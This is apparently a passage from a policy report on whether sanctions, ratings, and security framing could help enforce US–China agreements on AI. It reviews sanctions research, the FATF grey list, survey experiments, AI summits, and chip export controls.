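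In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) looked for this effect in 195 disputes in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. American law requires officials to announce many such threats, so researchers can count them. The target made significant concessions in 90 of the 135 disputes that ended with a threat (67 percent), but in only 25 of the 60 in which the United States imposed sanctions (42 percent). The difference was largest in labour disputes, where all seven imposed sanctions failed. In trade disputes, it fell just short of statistical significance. In the TIES dataset, which covers many more countries, 45 percent of successes came at the threat stage if negotiated settlements are counted as successes.

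Security threats are harder to find. Officials classify the documents, the target wants to hide that it gave in, and the sender may not want to embarrass an ally. Drezner found 39 cases in which Russia threatened or used economic pressure during the 1990s, while a standard list for the same period had five. His cases succeeded 59 percent of the time, against 40 percent on the standard list. But Drezner notes that the record can also overstate how well threats work, because governments may never make the threats they expect to fail.

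The usual explanation for why threats work is that each side anticipates what the other will do. Consider a target that would comply soon after sanctions began but hopes the sender is bluffing. Let V be the value of getting its way, C the cost of a short period of sanctions, and q the chance that the sender carries out its threat. Holding out is worth

(1 − q)V − qC

to the target, and giving in at once is worth zero. The target therefore gives in if q is greater than V/(V + C). With V at 20 and C at 30, the threshold is 40 percent. If a security frame doubles V to 40, it rises to 57 percent, so the sender must be more believable to get the same result.

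Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, used the TIES data to test predictions from a bargaining model of this kind. One such prediction is that threats work better when sanctions would cost the sender little. They found no support for the predictions they tested, and concluded that senders and targets seem to pay little attention to each other, at least in the way the theory assumes. Threats often work, but researchers do not know quite why. This is a reason to be cautious about any plan that relies on a rival correctly judging how determined the other side is.

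### Nuclear programmes that never started

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) applied the selection argument to nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that threatened to cut off aid to countries that traded in certain nuclear technology or tested a bomb. Miller found that sanctions since then had failed to halt programmes already under way but had deterred other governments from starting one. Governments that depend on US trade, aid or military protection have a lot to lose, so they tend not to start. Those that start anyway are mostly isolated, like North Korea, and have little left to lose from US sanctions.

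This is the best statistical evidence that economic tools can work on a vital security matter. Miller's dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, limits the deterrent effect to states within the American sphere of influence. Those states feared losing military protection, among other things. The United States does not provide such protection to China or Russia, so it cannot threaten to withdraw it.

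Threatening sanctions was not always an option, even with dependent states. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979, but restored it two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan continued its programme. The United States had given up economic pressure because of a competing security aim, not because it was reluctant to mix trade with security.

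Sanctions were also one of several policies. Bell et al. (2023) attribute the success of American non-proliferation policy first to the country's material power. They list sanctions alongside leverage over other states' civilian nuclear programmes and collaboration with the Soviet Union to build the non-proliferation regime. That collaboration is a useful precedent because two rivals kept their own arsenals while discouraging other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

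Deterrence also requires that compliance bring relief, because a government that expects penalties whatever it does has no economic reason to comply. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argued that the United States had weakened its sanctions by punishing adversaries, from Iraq to Libya, even after they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes.

### Why rivals concede less than allies

In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) explained why countries often give way to friends and defy enemies. A government that expects many more disputes with the sanctioning country worries that a concession now will weaken it in the next one, because it will have given up something useful or shown that pressure works. An ally expects fewer such disputes and can concentrate on the immediate costs. Rivals are therefore quick to sanction each other but gain little from it.

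Drezner contrasts Iraq with Israel. In 1991 the United States withheld guarantees for $10 billion in loans until Israel stopped building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the 1992 election, and the new government agreed to freeze new settlements in return for the guarantees. Israel faced much milder pressure than Iraq but made a larger concession, on what many Israelis saw as a security matter.

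The figures from Hufbauer and colleagues fit this account. Sanctions succeeded in 46 percent of observations where earlier relations were cordial, 33 percent where they were neutral and 19 percent where they were antagonistic. Modest goals did not help much between antagonists, where sanctions with such goals succeeded only 13 percent of the time, though this figure must rest on few cases. Part of the difference may come from selection. In Drezner's model, governments coerce an ally only when the sanctions would hurt the ally far more than themselves, so the disputes between allies that appear in the datasets are the easier ones to win.

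### Criticism from friends and rivals

Public criticism has a similar problem. Since 2008, UN members have examined one another's human rights records in the Universal Periodic Review. Every few years, each government answers the others' questions and receives their recommendations, which it can accept or merely note.

In a 2022 article on these recommendations, the political scientists Rochelle Terman and Joshua Byun found that governments press their rivals on sensitive subjects that could damage a regime's legitimacy, and raise safer ones with their friends. In earlier work with Erik Voeten, Terman found that states were more lenient towards strategic partners, but that governments were more likely to accept criticism from a partner than similar criticism from a state with weaker ties. Partners therefore have the most influence but are the least inclined to use it, while a government can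 easily dismiss a rival's criticism as hostility. Acceptance is a weak measure of success, because a government can accept a recommendation and then do nothing.

A powerful state can stay away from its review, as the United States did in November 2025. Israel missed one in 2013 but returned later that year after other governments pressed it to.

Regular ratings may be harder to dismiss, because the rater applies the same scale to everyone. The US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, for example, sorts countries into tiers. In 2015 the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that countries were more likely to criminalize trafficking after the report began to cover them or placed them on its watch list. Kelley's later book used leaked American diplomatic cables to show officials worrying about their country's tier. Countries in the lowest tier can lose some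 American aid, so the effect isn't purely reputational. The 2015 finding also concerns passing laws, which is easier than enforcing them.

Ratings are also open to political pressure, and a great power may find it easier to influence the rater than to change its conduct. Reuters reported in 2015 that senior American diplomats had overruled the State Department's trafficking experts on 14 of 17 disputed grades, including those of China and Malaysia. China was in the lowest tier every year from 2017 to 2025, so a poor grade alone did not change its conduct. The World Bank ended its ranking of business regulations in 2021, after investigators found that staff had altered data under pressure and improved China's position.

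### How the grey list works through banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members. Inspectors from other countries assess how well each government meets the standards. The FATF puts countries that have serious weaknesses but agree to fix them on a public "grey list", and it puts the worst cases on a blacklist.

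Banks treat a grey-listed country as riskier, check its payments more closely and sometimes drop its customers, although the FATF does not tell anyone to stop lending to it. Listing therefore puts economic as well as reputational pressure on a country without any government imposing a sanction. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries adopted laws against terrorist financing faster than unlisted countries, and she attributed much of the pressure to banks and investors.

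Estimates of the financial damage differ widely. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund compared 89 emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. A 2016 study of international payments by Matthew Collin and colleagues found that listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments but sent as many as before. Another group of economists studied an earlier blacklist and found no reliable effect on capital flows. Countries are often listed while they have other economic problems, which makes the effect of listing hard to isolate. Some also pass new laws to avoid being listed, so the comparison leaves out part of the list's influence, just as counts of imposed sanctions leave out successful threats.

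The pressure can affect even sensitive security matters, as it did in Pakistan, which the FATF grey-listed in June 2018. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. India and the United States blame his group for the 2008 Mumbai attacks, and Pakistan had detained and released him several times before. Pakistan left the list in October 2022. South Africa, listed in February 2023, completed a 22-point plan and left in October 2025.

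North Korea and Iran have spent years on the blacklist without satisfying the FATF. Like the countries with nuclear programmes in Miller's study, they were already largely cut off from Western finance. Other countries are too important to list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, but through 2025 its members did not agree to Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist the country. Assessors found in 2016 that the United States did not do enough to reveal who owned American companies, but the FATF never listed it. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

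### Powers that can retaliate

Governments sanction even countries that can retaliate. The United States is the most frequent target in the TIES dataset, with 103 cases, although many TIES cases are trade disputes. The record of such sanctions on vital security matters is short and mostly discouraging. The American embargo on Japan contributed to the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. In 1980, the United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union over its invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet Union bought grain elsewhere, and the United States lifted the embargo the following year under pressure from American farmers, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

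Drezner's more hopeful example is from 1990, when President George H. W. Bush made approval of a trade agreement conditional on a promise by the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, not to intervene militarily in Lithuania. The Soviet economy was failing and relations with Washington were improving, conditions under which Drezner expects concessions. Even so, Soviet troops killed 14 civilians in the Lithuanian capital in January 1991. None of the 40 successes on the 1990 list involved a great power giving up a major weapon under economic pressure alone.

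The evidence from dependent states applies best to third countries. If the United States and China agreed on limits to AI, each could use its trade, finance and technology to discourage its own partners from breaking them, much as Washington and Moscow did over nuclear weapons. Joint pressure would also leave a third country with fewer alternative partners. In TIES, multilateral sanctions succeeded 51 percent of the time and unilateral ones 31 percent, although some of this difference may arise because governments find it easier to assemble a coalition when they expect sanctions to succeed.

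When one of the two powers penalizes the other, it loses trade and faces retaliation. A violator therefore has reason to doubt that the other side will carry out a penalty, which lowers the expected penalty in the compliance inequality. Washington has also already used part of its leverage by controlling chip sales to China. Small penalties that both sides have accepted in advance, with a clear route to lifting them, would be more believable than a threat to cut off all trade. They could persuade a side to submit overdue reports or admit inspectors, where the gain from cheating is small, but probably not to accept a limit that it thought was denying it a decisive military lead.

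Published ratings could add to that pressure if banks, insurers and customers used them, as banks use the grey list. The rating body would have to publish its findings without a vote, since a great power or its allies could otherwise block its listing. It would also need money and staff that neither power could withdraw. Even then, the pressure would fall mainly on companies that need foreign customers and capital, and would hardly affect a secret military programme.

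## Text analyses and survey experiments on security framing

Statistics on sanctions and criticism cannot show whether calling an issue a security matter changed what anyone was willing to do, because they record only what happened after governments applied pressure. Researchers have tried to study the framing itself, either by counting themes in official texts to describe how governments talk about AI or by running survey experiments to test whether such talk changes opinion.

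### Counting themes in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 texts about AI from US government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "militarization" and "regulation", and calculated each theme's share of the codings in each document. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarization made up 10.67 percent of the codings and regulation 3.34 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, militarization made up 1.60 percent and regulation 20.32 percent.

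These figures fit the distinction between threat framing and risk framing, but they also reflect each document's purpose. Congress set up the commission to study national security, whereas executive orders are instructions to agencies. The problem is clearer in a 2020 Congressional Research Service report, where militarization made up 43.7 percent of the codings, four times the commission's share, even though the service explains issues to legislators and does not recommend policies. The report described military uses of AI, and a count of themes can't distinguish a description of military AI from an argument for it.

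Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted which themes appeared together. Regulation coincided with risk 66 times and with threat 7 times. Because they had coded risk about three times as often as threat, regulation accompanied risk at about three times the rate it accompanied threat. This suggests that risk language goes with regulation, though less strongly than the raw counts imply. Military language was linked more closely to naming an enemy than to describing a danger. Militarization accompanied "adversary" 7 percent of the time, but risk and threat only 2 to 3 percent of the time.

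The sample can't show how common security language is in American policy, because Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for government texts that discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. Even so, two of the 25 texts contained no security framing, including a State Department statement from 2024.

Software can classify far more documents than people can, but people still have to decide what counts as national security. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), two AI models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, classified 883 AI policy documents. Their classifications differed mainly on whether a document concerned "safety and security" or "national security". The distinction is hard to draw partly because the same cybersecurity rule may protect hospital records from criminals and power stations from a hostile state. An apparent rise in national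 security documents could therefore result solely from a change of model.

### Comparing China, the United States and the European Union

The line between safety and security is even harder to draw in Chinese, because the word *anquan* means both. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize a domestic audience of local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public to work harder on AI. Zeng traces this to old anxieties about technology, the regime's concern for its own security, and rivalry between great powers, and warns that the approach could turn China inward and damage its AI industry. China still sponsored a UN resolution on civilian AI in 2024, so a government can use security language at home and seek cooperation abroad.

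Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from China, the United States and the EU, published between 2023 and 2025. They linked terms that occurred within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. Their measure of how closely two terms x and y go together is

NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

where p(x) is the share of 15-word stretches that contain x, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means the terms meet as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together. Suppose that "safety" appears in 10 percent of stretches, "health" in 5 percent, and both in 2 percent. Chance predicts 0.5 percent, so the terms meet four times as often as expected and score 0.35.

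| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | high risk | risk | *anquan* (safety or security) |
| Terms closest to "safety" | health (0.517), security (0.319) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | stability (0.242), testing (0.226) |
| Terms best connected to other central terms | conformity assessment, notified body | education, employment | generated content, labelling |

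Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. In their account, the EU certifies a product, the United States improves a system's performance, and China supervises technology as part of managing society. If so, the parties to an agreement could all promise "AI safety" but check different things, which would make violations harder to detect. Negotiators can reduce this problem by defining terms and choosing something to measure, as they did in the Montreal Protocol. For AI, they could count chips or specify tests.

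In the EU texts, "health" is by far the closest neighbour of "safety", but in the Chinese texts "stability" leads "testing" by only 0.016, so swapping a few documents might have reversed their order. The kind of document also affects the results. The EU's AI Act regulates products, so conformity assessments would be central to it whatever Europeans thought about AI and war, and it excludes purely military systems. The American texts include Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

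### Who gains from security language

Even a perfect count of security language would not show whether the language moves an issue to a new forum or whether governments use it because they already want the move. *Who Securitizes?* (Arias 2022) examines this question in UN debates on climate change. It argues that the language comes from states that would gain control of the agenda if the issue moved, rather than from the countries in most danger. Sending climate change to the Security Council would give the Council's five permanent members more control and small island states less.

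*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which reanalyses the study, reports that the permanent members were indeed more likely to use security language and the islands less likely. Overall, UN discussion of climate change was not securitized. The result fits He and Feng's account, in which Pacific governments narrowed their own security frame to avoid losing control to stronger powers.

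The permanent members' interests differ, however. Arias has noted that France and the United Kingdom, whose international influence has declined, have a particular interest in strengthening the Council's authority. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution that would have made climate change a regular part of the Council's work on conflict. The securitizing move was public and had powerful sponsors, but it did not transfer the issue to the Council.

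If governments choose their language to suit the forum they prefer, security language and withdrawal will tend to appear together even if the language doesn't cause the withdrawal. The same doubt about causation applies to AI companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that security framing turns AI policy choices into questions of national survival and makes regulation very hard to defend. It notes that major AI companies adopted this framing when the US government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. But the companies also had commercial reasons to resist regulation, so they may have chosen the language to support a position they already held.

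### Experiments on refugees and data on surveillance

An experiment can avoid this problem because the researcher randomly assigns who sees the security frame. In *An Experimental Agenda for Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson (2017) urged scholars to use experiments to find out when securitizing moves succeed or fail. In *Securitization as a Theory of Media Effects*, Vultee first looked for security framing in news coverage, including the idea of a "war on terrorism", and then tested experimentally how such coverage affected people.

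Schnyder (2021), in *How Does a Security Frame Affect Support for Refugee Protection*, ran an experiment in France and Germany in the summer of 2019. One group read a paragraph warning that governments might be unable to tell refugees from terrorists, and a control group read nothing. The first group rated the importance of protecting refugees at 7.26 out of 10, and the control group rated it at 7.50, a difference that chance could easily explain. On another question, 77 percent of those who had read the warning wanted their country to admit at least as many refugees as before, compared with 67 percent of the control group. This is the opposite of the effect a security frame would be expected to have, but chance could explain this difference too.

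Schnyder cautions that these results do not prove the frame has no effect. Only 39 people read the warning and 46 did not. Given how much their ratings varied, an experiment of this size could reliably detect only effects of about 1.3 points or more on the 10-point scale. A smaller effect could still matter in politics. People in both countries had also heard politicians link refugees to terrorism for years, so the argument was not new to the control group.

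A much larger, non-experimental dataset points the other way. The 2016 round of the International Social Survey Programme asked people whether their government should have the right to monitor emails and other internet traffic. It then mentioned measures taken "in the name of national security" and asked whether the government should have the right to collect information about anyone in the country without their knowledge. Among more than 22,000 people in 29 countries, 33 percent were more favourable on the second question, 20 percent were less favourable, and 47 percent gave the same answer.

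Swedes and Norwegians were much more willing to accept surveillance when the question mentioned national security, while people in Hungary, India and Turkey were less willing. Neither voting for the governing party nor left-right position made a significant difference. One possible explanation is that people in less democratic countries suspect that "national security" means the security of the government. The comparison is imperfect because the two questions concern different kinds of surveillance and everyone answered them in the same order. The results still give a reason to doubt that a security frame tested on Americans would work the same way in China.

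### Public opinion on an AI arms race

The best-known experiment on AI rivalry appeared in 2019, before ChatGPT and before American controls on advanced AI chips. Zhang and Dafoe, in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, told all their American respondents that leading analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- A senior National Security Council official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead.
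- Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and called for using AI for the good of all people.

Only the Musk article clearly changed opinion. It led to a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The official's call to stay ahead of China and Hawking's appeal to a common humanity had little effect. Since Musk and Hawking warned of the same danger, the difference may come from the messenger, the wording or chance. Even the control group had read about an arms race, so the experiment had no group without a security frame and measured only the effect of adding another message to that frame.

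Respondents did not treat arming and cooperating as opposites. Support for military investment was almost uncorrelated with support for cooperation with China (−0.05). Of those who wanted cooperation, 29 percent also wanted more military investment, although respondents were told that investment might worsen the race and that the United States might lose some of its advantages by cooperating.

In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated how much Chinese leadership would concern them at 6 or more. Respondents more familiar with AI applications rated American leadership as more important but were no more worried about China. RAND infers that the worry is about China in general and has little to do with AI. If so,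 describing AI differently might do little to reduce it.

### Where people want international rules

Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment from December 2025 in which 14,239 people in seven countries compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Because each feature varied independently, they could estimate how much it changed a proposal's chance of being chosen.

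Safety mattered most, since people chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large. That preference was modest for work and policing and stronger for warfare. A simple version of the common claim would predict the reverse, that people want their own government to keep control of the uses that are most military.

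The seven-country average hides national differences that matter for any agreement between the leading AI powers. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Neither the Chinese nor the American public opposed regulation itself, and average support for regulating AI was highest in China. The stronger preference for international rules in warfare is also a pooled result, so it doesn't show what Chinese or American respondents want for military AI.

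The order of the questions mattered too. The preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger when a subject came third than when it came first, a difference nearly as large as the average preference. Lundgren and Tallberg randomized the order, so this shouldn't distort the comparison between warfare and work, but the effect suggests that many people hold no firm view. The experiment also compared two subjects, work and war, rather than two descriptions of the same subject. People may have wanted international rules for warfare because weapons cross borders, regardless of how politicians describe them.

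*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. The survey asked about six military uses of AI, from advice that a human can reject to weapons that kill without human control. Respondents in every country supported fully autonomous weapons the least. People who saw AI as risky supported military AI more, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose it. They suggest that some respondents see military AI as both dangerous and necessary.

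Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky also more strongly preferred safety rules. A government could therefore cite the same public fear to justify either signing an agreement or building weapons. Researchers did not test in either survey whether people would support trade penalties against a country that broke AI rules, the opinion that matters most for economic tools.

### The officials who choose forums

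Ministers, legislators and civil servants decide which body handles AI, and voters influence them only loosely, as Britain's decision to join the Iraq war showed. Lundgren and Tallberg compared better-educated, higher-paid professionals and managers with everyone else and found no significant difference in whether they preferred national or international rules, but most such people have no part in foreign policy. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that local officials' support for regulating AI was higher in 2023 than in 2022, but these officials have no part in foreign policy either, such as negotiations with China.

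*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, conducted between April and July 2026. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10 percent were opposed, although this group should have been among the most hostile if a security outlook made people reject agreements. Two-thirds were concerned about the lack of international norms for military AI.

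They were much less sure that international efforts would work. Only 44 percent rated international coordination as an effective way to reduce catastrophic risks, the lowest figure for any measure listed, while about three-quarters rated testing and evaluation as effective. Fifty-four percent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. Some who gave qualified answers on arms control doubted that anyone could design or enforce the agreements. Their doubts were mostly about whether agreements would work, rather than whether to consider them.

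The sample probably makes support for agreements look stronger than it is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks, which favours people already interested in AI risk. All respondents were based in the United States, and the survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Many respondents had also left government, and former officials can endorse an agreement without having to defend it to a president or Congress.

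A direct test would give officials the same account of a country breaking an AI agreement, but tell half of them that the broken rule was a safety standard and the rest that it protected national security. It would then ask whether they would publish the violation, cut off chip sales or offer technical help. Finding enough officials would be difficult. If about half would support a given penalty, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to detect a five-point difference reliably. A sample of 111 split in two could reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more. Few governments would let that many senior officials take part, so evidence about their reactions has to come mainly from what governments do, such as renaming their AI safety institutes or taking AI to a different forum.

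## AI forums and the pressure applied so far

Governments have met regularly to discuss advanced AI only since 2023, and no global agreement yet limits it. The record shows where they were still willing to talk once security language became common, and which economic and reputational tools they used. It provides less evidence of how they would punish a broken promise, because so far they have mostly applied pressure to compete with rivals rather than to enforce a rule both sides had accepted.

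### Where governments have discussed AI

| Forum | What happened to the work | Reason governments gave |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Continued, with less attention to safety | Innovation and wider access |
| British and American AI institutes | Continued with narrower tasks | Security in Britain, innovation in the United States |
| International standards committee on AI | Continued, with China and the United States both taking part | None needed |
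| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Went ahead despite American opposition | The United States objected to UN authority over AI |
| US–China talks | Lapsed after 2024 and resumed in 2026 | Shared risks, including AI incidents |

The first AI summits focused on safety. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to define in advance the risks that would make them hold back a model. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused less on safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed its statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

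The United States and Britain gave different reasons for not signing the Paris statement. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts. The British government said that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and paid too little attention to national security. A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and China both signed a non-binding declaration, mostly about access and economic benefits. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

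Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test new models. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, leaving aside bias and freedom of speech. The government gave security as its reason for the change, which narrowed the institute's work without ending it. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre still kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the US government also told it to assess foreign AI systems.

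The two institutes helped found a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were nine countries and the EU, and China was not among them. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name too. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the text of an agreement known as the Paris Call, refers to it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The signatories expect it to help make test results comparable between countries, so they still see it as a working technical body.

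Work on technical standards has changed least. A joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission has worked on AI since 2017, and in December 2023 it published a standard on how organizations should manage their AI systems. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that set rules and standards, so in this case rivalry gave the United States a reason to attend.

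The UN General Assembly voted in August 2025 to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. In February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour of the panel's membership, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach. The Security Council has also debated AI several times, including on 23 September 2026, but it has not taken the subject away from the Assembly.

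No government stopped work in any of these forums by declaring AI too sensitive to discuss, but the reasons governments gave for their objections may be incomplete. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a belief among officials that every month gained in AI development is worth more to national security than any oversight. An official who believes this can object to a rule on economic grounds while also being concerned about China.

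### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments took their next formal steps during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, when they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

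The official statements, set side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the American term. The name matters little, but the two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident, and neither statement defines one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders finished their talks without a formal AI agreement.

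Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would be much broader than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. But Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how it would work. Even a human who approves hundreds of computer-selected targets an hour could be described as "involved". At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global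 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

These talks count against the idea that rivals stop cooperating on a technology once they consider it strategic. But they fall far short of a cooperative regime, since they have no agreed limits, reporting duties or independent staff. The United States talks to China directly about AI while rejecting a UN role, so part of the issue has moved from forums open to every country into a channel between the two leading powers. That channel may suit a bilateral agreement, but other countries will have little say in it.

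### Chip controls and bargaining since 2022

American chip controls are the main economic tool any government has used over AI. The most advanced AI models need thousands of specialized chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes.

| Date | American action |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips |
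| October 2023 | Covers slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay under the limits |
| January 2025 | Announces limits on chip sales to most of the world |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China |
| May 2025 | Drops the worldwide limits before they take effect |
| July–August 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 again, in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
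| December 2025 | Agrees to sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, for a 25 percent share |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to advanced chips and adds licence requirements for five countries |

The 2022 controls had an openly military purpose. Officials said China was using advanced computing to modernize its armed forces, and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had said weeks earlier that the United States needed as large a lead as possible in such technologies. The controls denied China a capability and were not tied to any demand that it change a particular policy. Pape would call this economic warfare, which differs from penalizing a country until it complies.

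The latest rule covers cloud computing, which let Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that foreign data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need additional licences, because the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. The department issued the rule on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, which went ahead on schedule.

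China's strongest reply has been to use its control over rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and other components. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of world refining above 90 percent. In April 2025, China began to require licences for exports of seven of them. In October it announced controls on five more and extended its rules to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States had done with chips.

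China then suspended the October measures for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension, but only until 10 January 2027, when the wider trade truce also expires. A separate pause on other mineral controls runs until 27 January, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). The April licences remain in force.

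Economic tools are therefore politically feasible for both sides, even against a power that can retaliate, but retaliation has limited them. China's October measures won it relief from an American rule within weeks, and a country that broke an AI agreement could try to bargain its way out of a penalty the same way.

### How much leverage the chips still provide

The controls have left China short of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This comparison doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, since China could spread its chips over more sites. But Epoch AI also found that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

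Smuggling has narrowed the gap. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total had reached China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is roughly a million chips. Any such figure is uncertain because smugglers hide their sales, but even a fraction of it would be a serious enforcement failure.

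Chinese chips are also improving. TechNode reported in December 2026 that the AI company DeepSeek was using Huawei's Ascend 950 chips for a substantial part of the live traffic to one of its models. This reduces what China would lose if supplies stopped, but it doesn't show that China can do without Nvidia, because training a large model is harder to move to new chips than answering users' questions. American leverage is probably large today and likely to shrink, partly because the controls gave Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei.

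### Lifting a control as a reward

An AI agreement might offer China more chips in return for accepting limits. The reversals of 2025 show that Washington can lift chip controls, even those it had justified on security grounds. But it did so for revenue, and amid bargaining over trade and rare earths. No reversal rewarded China for making its AI safer. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington adjusts the controls in response to China's bargaining power more than its conduct.

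The promise of chips can also be harder to believe than the threat to withhold them. Suppose that a Chinese limit on dangerous AI is worth 10 a year to the United States, which loses 6 a year in military advantage by supplying the chips. It gains 4 by keeping the bargain. If China cheats, the United States loses 6 and gets nothing in return, so its threat to stop deliveries is credible. But if new officials put the military loss from the same chips at 12, the United States would do better to break its promise even if China had kept every term. A strong security frame therefore makes it harder to believe that compliance will bring relief.

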